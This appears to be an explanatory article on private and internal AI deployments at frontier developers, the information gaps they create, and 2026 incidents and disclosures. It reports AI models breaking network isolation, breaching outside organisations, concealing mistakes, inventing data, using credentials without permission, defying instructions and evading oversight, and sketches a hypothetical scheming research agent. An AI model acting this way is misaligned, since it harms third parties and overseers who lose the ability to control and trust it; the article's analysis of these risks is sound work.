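# Disclosure and safety screening of large AI deployments that the public cannot see

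## What is a private AI deployment, and what can outsiders not see?

A private AI deployment is the working use of an artificial intelligence system that the public cannot access or observe. The user may be the company that built the system, a few partners it has selected, or a government or large customer with a closed arrangement. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. These companies often use their newest models for real work internally before anyone outside can try them, and some models never go on sale.

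The term "working use" separates deployment from testing. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count a system as deployed once it performs tasks and generates value for the organisation that made it. The line is blurry in practice, because staff who begin by trying a new model on their own code may depend on it a month later without anyone having decided to deploy it.

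### Three forms

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for real work inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was already using it "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, meaning many-step tasks that a model carries out with some independence.

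In a restricted release, only selected outsiders get access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer written mostly by researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions early-access programmes for artists. Larger restricted releases may follow. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), relayed an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their strongest models in-house or open them only for particular uses, such as corporate work, science and mathematics.

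Closed use by a government or large customer is the hardest form of private deployment to document. Stix and colleagues name government partners among those who might get early access, for policy or national security reasons, but give no example. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes a partial one from July 2025, when a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. So someone in government had access to a developer's internal systems. The leak does not show what, if anything, the government was using them for.

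### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively" in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" within the developer, whether or not the company also sells the model. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure.

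Customers can use Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Under the exclusive definition, a version of Codex that customers can use is not internally deployed, even while OpenAI uses it to help train its successor. A developer could therefore take a model out of the category by putting it on sale, even if its internal use stayed the same. Charnock and colleagues' definition covers Codex both before and after it goes on sale.

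But Charnock and colleagues' definition has a gap too. Kwon and Casper describe a company that runs a highly capable system on detailed data about its users' behaviour to keep them engaged. If nobody else can use the system, this is internal deployment in the exclusive sense, but it does not obviously match any task on Charnock and colleagues' list. Charnock and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model only its developer can use will very likely do privileged work as well, which is probably right for the most capable models. They also grant that exclusivity brings some risks of its own, since outsiders have particular trouble assessing the abilities of a model they have never used, or the damage if somebody stole it. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for those cases.

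The most workable definition of internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company also sells the system. Under this broad definition, the model may be public even though the company's own use of it is private. For example, anyone can become a customer of Codex, but nobody outside OpenAI can watch what it does to a training run there. The wording also has legal consequences. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all as an open question.

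### How an internal system can differ from the public one

Customers interact with a system that combines a trained model with instructions, filters and tools the model can use. Two systems built on the same model can behave very differently.

Before release, a developer usually trains a model to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous inputs or outputs). Inside the company, researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. According to Kwon and Casper, the company accepts more risk in return for better performance because employees are not anonymous strangers. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce capability, and that the usual commercial reasons for investing in them (reputation, customers who want a reliable product) matter less when there are no customers. Safeguards can be missing for months.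 Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons assistance had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of these conversations at 133 million.

Permissions also differ. A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers, but an internal research system might read the company's code, write to parts of it, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. With enough of these permissions, it could alter the training of its successors or the tools that staff use to oversee it. Employees may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, and so use the system for their own purposes. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that in 2025 they had no public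 evidence of which permissions any company actually granted, so their account describes what is plausible. Kwon and Casper write more confidently, but they too mostly describe what internal systems "can" receive.

Customers who build on a product want it to stay the same, which pushes its developer towards numbered releases. An internal system is under no comparable pressure, so engineers can retrain it on the company's code one week, connect it to other models the next, and split it into variants for different teams. Each change may look minor, but by March the system may be rather different from the one tested for safety in January. Large training runs still produce distinct generations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's November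 2026 report, which says that training runs for Models 2, 3 and 4 ended in July, August–September and September–October. Each generation also changes continuously through further training and changes to its tools and permissions.

### Five things outsiders may not see

Kwon and Casper describe what governments and the public cannot reliably determine about internal systems. Their account can be slightly rearranged into five items, and Model 2 is an example of how unevenly these can become public.

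1. That a system exists. Outsiders know of Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. METR's report also covered a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart with three points marked "internal models", for August, September and November, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The dates alone do not settle whether these are models that METR had already described.

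2. How much it is used, and for what. Anthropic named the kinds of work that Model 2 does, but "heavily" is not a quantity. The share of the company's internal computing that goes to such models, one of the figures Charnock and colleagues would like developers to report, would be far more informative.

3. What it can do. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. It also said that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

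4. How it is guarded: which filters run, who has access, who reviews the output. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic held a 24-hour period of alignment stress-testing before it opened an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to wide internal use. Whether a safeguard exists and whether it is switched on are separate facts, as the eleven months without classifiers make plain.

5. What has gone wrong. OpenAI has disclosed that an internal research model broke through its network isolation, and that the company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. unwire.hk also relays claims by Axios' unnamed sources that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic conceal their reasoning and get round safety limits. Those claims are much harder to check.

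Knowing one of these things reveals little about the others. A point on Anthropic's chart shows that a model exists and roughly how capable it is, but not its daily work, safeguards or failures. Readers of a voluntary report also can't tell what it leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought better of Anthropic for the August disclosures, provided the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

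### Hidden characteristics and hidden actions

An information asymmetry exists when one party, here the developer, knows facts that others need but cannot observe. Every AI product involves some asymmetry, but outsiders can learn about a public product without its developer's cooperation because users complain, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors take an interest, none of which happens with internal use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged the general point in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that because most research happens within the frontier companies, outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating.

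Economists divide what one party to a deal cannot see about the other into hidden characteristics and hidden actions. A health insurer cannot see how ill an applicant already is (a hidden characteristic) or how carefully she will live once she has the policy (a hidden action). In a private AI deployment, the hidden characteristics are the system's abilities, its tendency to deceive, and the weak points in its filters. The hidden actions are what the company does with the system, such as the jobs and permissions it assigns and whether anyone reads the monitoring logs. Past incidents are evidence about both.

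The distinction matters because a remedy for one may not help with the other. An outside test can show what a model can do on the day of the test, but not what the company does with it the next week. The problem is worse for internal systems, because the company keeps changing the tested characteristics by training the model further and giving it more tools.

Information asymmetry can explain only some of what outsiders cannot see, because it assumes that the developer has the information. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers often discover what a system can do, including harmful abilities, only by using it, and Anthropic's doubts about its own tests of Model 2 fit that suspicion. Requiring a company to disclose what it knows would not reveal abilities it has yet to discover.

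Where the developer does know, disclosure, signalling and screening can narrow the gap. Disclosure is giving information about a deployment to the public, a regulator or a chosen third party. Signalling is a costly act by which the informed party shows what it knows about itself, as when a developer that trusts its safeguards pays outsiders to attack them. In screening, the uninformed party sets a test or a choice of terms to which safe and unsafe parties respond differently, revealing which they are. Safety screening is the use of screening by outsiders to separate acceptably safe AI deployments from unsafe ones.

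### Why internal deployment might matter

Stix and colleagues have two main worries, and both begin with AI systems doing AI research. A company uses its best model to help build the next one, then gives the new model that job, and repeats. A fault in one model can pass to later ones. They worry most about misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what its developers intended, and especially about scheming, where the system pursues such goals covertly and strategically.

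Their example is a hypothetical system with the broad mission of improving AI research. It cuts training costs to a third, and its impressed developers give it more autonomy. It then runs into lengthy reviews and people who want to change its objective. Quietly working around these obstacles brings better results, so training rewards it. In time, the system routinely seeks resources and avoids oversight while helping to build its successors. By 2025, researchers had seen only what Stix and colleagues call incompetent scheming, in controlled settings. Developers take the possibility seriously, and Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview examines "persistent rogue internal deployment" as one pathway to harm.

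Faster AI progress would leave less time to catch a fault. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same performance needs a third of the computing a year later. They then suppose that AI assistance raises the yearly factor to nine. Because nine is three times three, a year of progress at the old pace would take six months. They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it only doubles the exponential growth rate. Tripling that rate would require a yearly factor of 27, and a year of progress at the old pace would then take four months.

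METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. That is roughly the doubling that Stix and colleagues had offered as a hypothetical, which no longer looks far-fetched. But an index of benchmark scores does not measure algorithmic efficiency, and METR found that human researchers still controlled the process, so this is not the runaway loop described in the primer.

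Another worry is that one company could accumulate power without anyone noticing. Until now, outsiders could infer a good deal about AI progress from hardware, because large advances came with large purchases of chips and energy. If the gains come from better software, outsiders lose that sign. An executive and a few trusted researchers with sole access to a far superior system could then outcompete other firms, make governments dependent on them or, in the extreme case, help to overthrow an elected government.

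METR's findings support the premise. METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an observer counting chips would have missed it, and the public learned of it because Anthropic had invited METR in. There is much less evidence for the rest of the argument, which requires one company to pull far ahead, stay there, and keep its lead secret. The last condition looks doubtful at present, because more than two dozen people spoke to Axios in November 2026 about models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released.

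## Are the largest deployments kept out of public view?

Some of the largest deployments are kept out of public view, at least for a while. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI used models that the public could not try, and Anthropic used at least one for six weeks before announcing it. Most of the known models came to light because the company chose to publicise them. Much less is known about the scale of their use. The companies have published a few figures about internal use, but outsiders can't compare them with the computing that serves customers. Both companies have had unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell, though it is hard to say how much stronger.

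The answer also depends on what "largest" means. The largest deployments by number of users are public products, because only a public product can reach a mass market. A private deployment could be the largest by computing power or by how much AI research depends on it.

### How unreleased models came to light

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced the model and published its *System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's abilities and behaviour, but did not put the model on general sale. According to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026), the model had exposed thousands of unfixed vulnerabilities in common software, and Anthropic shared a version with certain companies so that they could strengthen their defences.

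The versions that staff used in those six weeks probably behaved worse than the one partners received. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on Anthropic's own documents, in which the company attributes nearly all the severe incidents to earlier internal versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might have brought Mythos into view sooner. Under the version that took effect on the day internal use began, Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets that condition.

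OpenAI publicised one unreleased model's achievements before disclosing its safety problems. In May 2026 it announced mathematical results from a long-horizon model, meaning one built to work on a task for a long time. In July it disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn the model from internal use over safety problems, including an incident in which the model posted benchmark results publicly against instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI took ten weeks or more to disclose that incident, and that the May announcement, two months before the disclosure, did not mention misalignment. If both intervals are right, the incident happened before the May announcement, although OpenAI may not have understood it yet.

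OpenAI claimed in September that a non-public system had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to other open problems in October. It is unclear whether the May model or a successor produced them.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI itself did not acknowledge a delay until 18 November. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's developers needed more time to bring the model up to the company's safety standards. That sounds like a postponement, so "shelved" may have been too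 strong. Neither account establishes that staff use the model for real work, so although GPT-6.1 Astra is certainly unreleased, it may not be a private deployment.

The last case began with Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a 10 August post about an "unreleased research version of Claude". A staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis makes a prediction about the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these points fit the prediction, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

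On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted what he believed to be a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis on his personal website and credited Claude with crucial steps. His announcement did not specify the version of Claude (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*), and Anthropic declined to comment to Eisenstadt and Metz (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). Four days later, the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) said it was an unreleased research version, but gave no source for that detail. This is plausible given the August post, but as far as is known, Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it.

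| System | First known internal use | Announced or reported | Who revealed it | Still undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Its share of internal computing; redacted parts of its risk report |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | By May 2026 | May 2026 (mathematics); July 2026 (safety problems) | OpenAI | When staff first used it; how much work it does now |
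| OpenAI's later mathematics system | By September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI | Whether it is the May model or a successor |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests by September 2026; working use unconfirmed | 28 September 2026 | Wall Street Journal; OpenAI acknowledged a delay on 18 November | Whether staff use it for real work |
| Claude research version | By early August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Anthropic | What else it does inside the company |
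| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | About early October 2026 | 20 November 2026 (proof); 24 November (unreleased status) | Alpöge; then Mills | Which version it was; how much computing it used |

The October date in the last row is an inference. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof for about six weeks, which would put the start around 9 October.

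### Is the Riemann proof correct?

The largest deployments are almost certainly kept out of public view. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Such a proof can still mislead if the code proves a different statement from the famous one, if it relies on a hidden assumption, or if the checking program has a bug.

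Within a day, volunteers were checking all of these. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, expresses "full confidence" in the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

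On 25 November a team at Anthropic published two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors. Alpöge had by then admitted that he was joking about a written draft of more than 250,000 pages. The joke had confused people but has no bearing on the code. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so official recognition will take at least two years. A readable account of the argument is also unfinished.

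This is unusually good evidence about hidden capability because outsiders who have never used the model can check what it helped to produce. But it is evidence about a model and a mathematician working together. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Knowing how many attempts failed and what the successful one cost would make it much easier to judge how capable the model is. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* adds that such ability may not extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

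The case also shows how quickly a disclosure can go out of date. In August, Anthropic did not expect the techniques behind the 67.2% result to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. That may still be right, since Alpöge's proof builds on a different line of work, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument. But the August post gave readers little reason to expect a full proof by November.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

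Most claims about what unreleased models can do, or how badly they behave, rest on the word of people inside the companies, though mathematical proofs are an exception. For her Axios report, Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at the companies debated whether to keep the strongest models in-house and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

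All two dozen sources are anonymous. That is a large number for a story like this, and outright invention seems unlikely, but readers cannot tell how many had worked with the models and how many had heard about them from colleagues. The story also gives no test results to show how much more powerful "far more powerful" means. The researcher Mills quotes on deception was predicting that if companies build models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick them. That is a reasonable worry, but it isn't an observation of any existing model.

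In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. In these statements, neither company confirmed or denied that its internal models were hard to control. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report also includes no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

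Other evidence supports parts of the account. The Riemann proof fits the claim about capability, and OpenAI's training pauses and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra fit the claim about control. The allegations of hidden reasoning and invented "cover stories" have much weaker support. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants the public to hear directly from the employees. Named testimony with details that others could check would be much stronger evidence than additional anonymous quotations.

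### How much internal use is there?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026, the company said that roughly 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work inside the company at any given time, according to Scripps News. Claude had some part in 90% of the company's research and development and "led" 26%, up from effectively zero in February. Anthropic defines Claude as leading when it can take a task from a high-level prompt to a finished result while a human mainly reviews and approves.

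The 26% is for August 2026. Anthropic measured it using its own models as raters, as it acknowledges in its September post on the pace of AI development. Those models might overrate Claude's contribution or miss the human judgement that went into a task before anyone typed a prompt. The percentage also depends on how research is divided into tasks. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while doing far less than a quarter of the difficult work.

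The count of agents has a different weakness. An agent might spend two minutes fixing a test or a whole day running an experiment, so 30,000 agents could use very different amounts of computing. They are not necessarily equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers.

OpenAI's best-known figure is a growth rate. In July 2026 Transformer reported OpenAI's disclosure that, over six months, it had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold. This is also the company's own measurement. If Transformer's wording is exact, the starting share was at most 1%, because a share cannot exceed 100%. The hundredfold increase is consistent with a rise from 0.5% to 50%, which would make internal coding one of OpenAI's main uses of computing, or from 0.01% to 1%, which would make it small but no longer negligible.

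Business Today, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems. An effort of this size on one mathematics problem suggests that a developer can assemble a very large private deployment at short notice, for a purpose outsiders learn of only afterwards.

These numbers are strong evidence that internal use is large and growing fast, but they do not establish that it is larger than customer use. To settle that, a company would have to report how much of its computing goes to running models for its own staff and how much to running them for customers over the same month. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report a similar figure.

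### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

In April 2026, Axios' *We've been warned* claimed that AI companies were growing less transparent as their models grew more powerful, but it offered no measure of transparency. The record since then has been mixed. Anthropic described Model 2 in August, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published reports in September on their internal AI use or its failures. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures that Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as the kind developers usually guard as trade secrets.

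Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure progress, OpenAI gives a model some text that it kept out of the training data, in this case from the company's own code. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of one). The log-perplexity is the average, over all N tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

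L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token (strictly, a geometric mean) is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% for the mathematical model and about 50% for a model scoring between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki argues that large new abilities have appeared over these seemingly small steps, and that nobody could tell beforehand which ability would come at which score.

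The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the accompanying chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The second gap is about the closest outsiders have to a measurement of how far OpenAI's private models are ahead of its public ones.

Log-perplexity is only a partial measure of capability, though. On the same chart GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them and GPT-5.2 is much more capable. Log-perplexity does not capture most of that progress, which came after pretraining, when OpenAI taught its models to reason at length. A small gap on the chart could therefore correspond to a large difference in capability. Pachocki concedes this, and also that scores from different companies are hard to compare because they train and test on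 different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the same objection from Microsoft's AI chief. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the chart's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

Pachocki admits that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he judged the need for shared safety measures more important. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He did not propose an initial limit or a date. Anthropic followed in December with its own chart, which has three points marked as internal models.

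The essay's one useful remark about what OpenAI's internal models do is that AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. Pachocki still attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and he does not say which AI systems contributed or how much.

### Restricted releases and closed installations

Developers tend to announce restricted releases, so their existence is fairly easy to document. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. The public can learn a good deal about the underlying model by using Fable 5, but can't try the version that would be more dangerous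 if misused.

Anthropic had practical reasons to speak openly about the earlier Mythos Preview. It told Axios that other companies might release models with similar powers within six to 18 months, and that the security industry needed to know. The public can see much less of what partners do with these models and how heavily they use them.

The evidence is thinnest for classified government use and for closed installations at large customers. The table contains no cases of either kind, and the xAI leak is only a partial example. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such use is rare, because officials who reveal a classified system risk prosecution, and a bank or an arms manufacturer has no product launch at which to mention its private one. In some closed installations, the developer may supply the model but be unable to see the customer's requests, so even full disclosure by the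 developer would leave most of the use hidden.

### Why known cases can't show how common hidden use is

The table has a selection problem because it includes only deployments that somebody revealed. If outsiders know of six hidden deployments, the total could be seven, with one still secret, or sixty, with one in ten revealed. Nobody can estimate the total from the six known cases without some idea of how likely a deployment is to become public.

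The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Companies announce models that solve famous problems, and journalists hear about models that frighten the staff. A model that generates training data and does nothing impressive or alarming is much less likely to attract attention, even if it uses more computing power than all the mathematical models combined.

The delays in the table have a similar bias. Mythos Preview's delay is six weeks because Anthropic announced the model at that point. A model that a company has used for a year and still not mentioned isn't counted. So the average known delay probably understates the average for all hidden deployments, possibly by a lot.

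Every case in the table is from Anthropic or OpenAI, but this doesn't show that they hide the most, since they may disclose and leak the most. There is less reason to expect leaks from a developer with quieter staff, or one in a country where talking to reporters is more dangerous.

### Secrecy and ordinary delay

Companies in every industry use products internally before launching them, so a gap between internal use and release doesn't prove concealment. In AI, the gap may be a good sign, because a developer that finds a problem should take longer to release. Judged by the length of that gap, GPT-6.1 Astra would count as one of the more secretive cases, but OpenAI said it delayed the release to meet its own safety standards.

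A better test is whether the company withheld a specific fact that it knew and had an obvious occasion to mention. The six weeks before the announcement of Mythos Preview look mostly like ordinary delay, since Anthropic then published a system card for a model it was not selling to the public. Anthropic deliberately kept parts of the model's risk report secret, but it was open about doing so. It states that it removed text that could help people misuse the model, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit, and it let an internal review team read the full version. OpenAI's May announcement is more troubling. If the company already knew that its mathematical model had broken instructions, it publicised only the flattering part of the story and withheld the rest for two months. The delay is easier to excuse if it was still investigating.

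Alpöge's proof is hard to classify. He wrote that he had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about announcing it, and that "there was a constraint to respect", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The announcement came a day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it would be wrong, but he did not explain the constraint.

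A company's motive for a delay matters when judging its honesty but, as METR argued in January 2025, it matters much less for the danger. At the time, most developers' safety policies centred on testing a model before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that this approach comes from products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. An AI model can harm the public before anyone buys it. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue its own goals while working inside the company. A test just before release comes too late for all of these. The model can be stolen as soon as it exists, even if the company stops using it.

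METR thought testing before release was necessary to stop outside criminals from misusing a model. But it also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to monitor what models do inside the company. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is a step in that direction, though a day is a short time to examine a model that the company later judged too dangerous to sell.

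METR also argued that people exposed to a risk deserve to know how the developer is managing it, and that independent experts should scrutinise the measures. It did not ask companies to announce every model immediately. Keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. That protection weakens as staff, partners and reporters learn of the model. By November 2026, any competent thief would have assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models worth stealing.

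## How does the lack of information affect people outside the company?

People outside the company have to make decisions without facts that its staff know or could find out. The victim of a break-in may leave a security hole open because nobody has told them about the intruder. A government may write rules based on last year's models, and a customer may rely on figures that an AI system made up. Several incidents in 2026 are good evidence of how long such facts take to reach the people who need them.

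### How long outsiders waited

The table lists the dates of four incidents from 2026. Hugging Face is a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, and Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Developer told the victim | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models | Weekend of 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
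| Break-in at the Australian Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three | 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed it |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked out most of the Hugging Face dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The Anthropic dates come from Hamit (2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

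Part of each delay came before the developer knew what its AI had done, and the rest came after. A rule requiring companies to report what they know can shorten only the second part, when they are withholding it.

The delay over Hugging Face was nearly all ignorance. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose. OpenAI was meanwhile investigating odd activity in its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned, according to Willison, that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI published its role the next day. (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts one day more than these dates imply.)

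OpenAI could have known sooner, though. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that by late May one of OpenAI's teams had noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident does not help if the developer misses such signals, and it might even give a company a reason not to look for them.

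Anthropic did not know about its earliest break-in for about three months, then told the victims within three days of finding out. It checked its records only because OpenAI had made a public statement on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three cases. One company's disclosure can therefore lead another to discover incidents it had missed.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after the break-in. It had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so it was unaware for at most 54 days and then withheld what it knew for at least 29. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports the Prime Minister's account that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that its protocols "were not up to scratch here". That sounds more like disorganisation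 than concealment, but outsiders have no good way to check.

Google's four months can't be divided like this without the date on which the company found out.

### OpenAI's six reports

On 16 September, six days after the email to Australia, OpenAI published reports on six earlier incidents and a voluntary framework for reporting more of them. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as unexpected or concerning behaviour observed over the previous six months. In these incidents, models concealed mistakes, invented data, used an access key without permission, uploaded files to the public internet, and passed messages between test environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

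Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the event date and the discovery date for two of the six safety incidents. In one, the model used the access key on 15 May, and OpenAI found out ten days later but took another 114 days to publish. In the other, an unreleased model inserted stray instructions into summaries of its own work, and OpenAI took 22 days to notice and 38 more to publish. Most of the delay in both cases therefore came after OpenAI knew about the incident, although it presumably spent some of that time investigating.

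Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives a timetable of six business days for simple cases, 12 for those needing a minor investigation, and no fixed limit for complex ones. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Cases that affect third parties generally count as complex and so have no fixed time limit, which may be why the Medicare break-in was not among the six.

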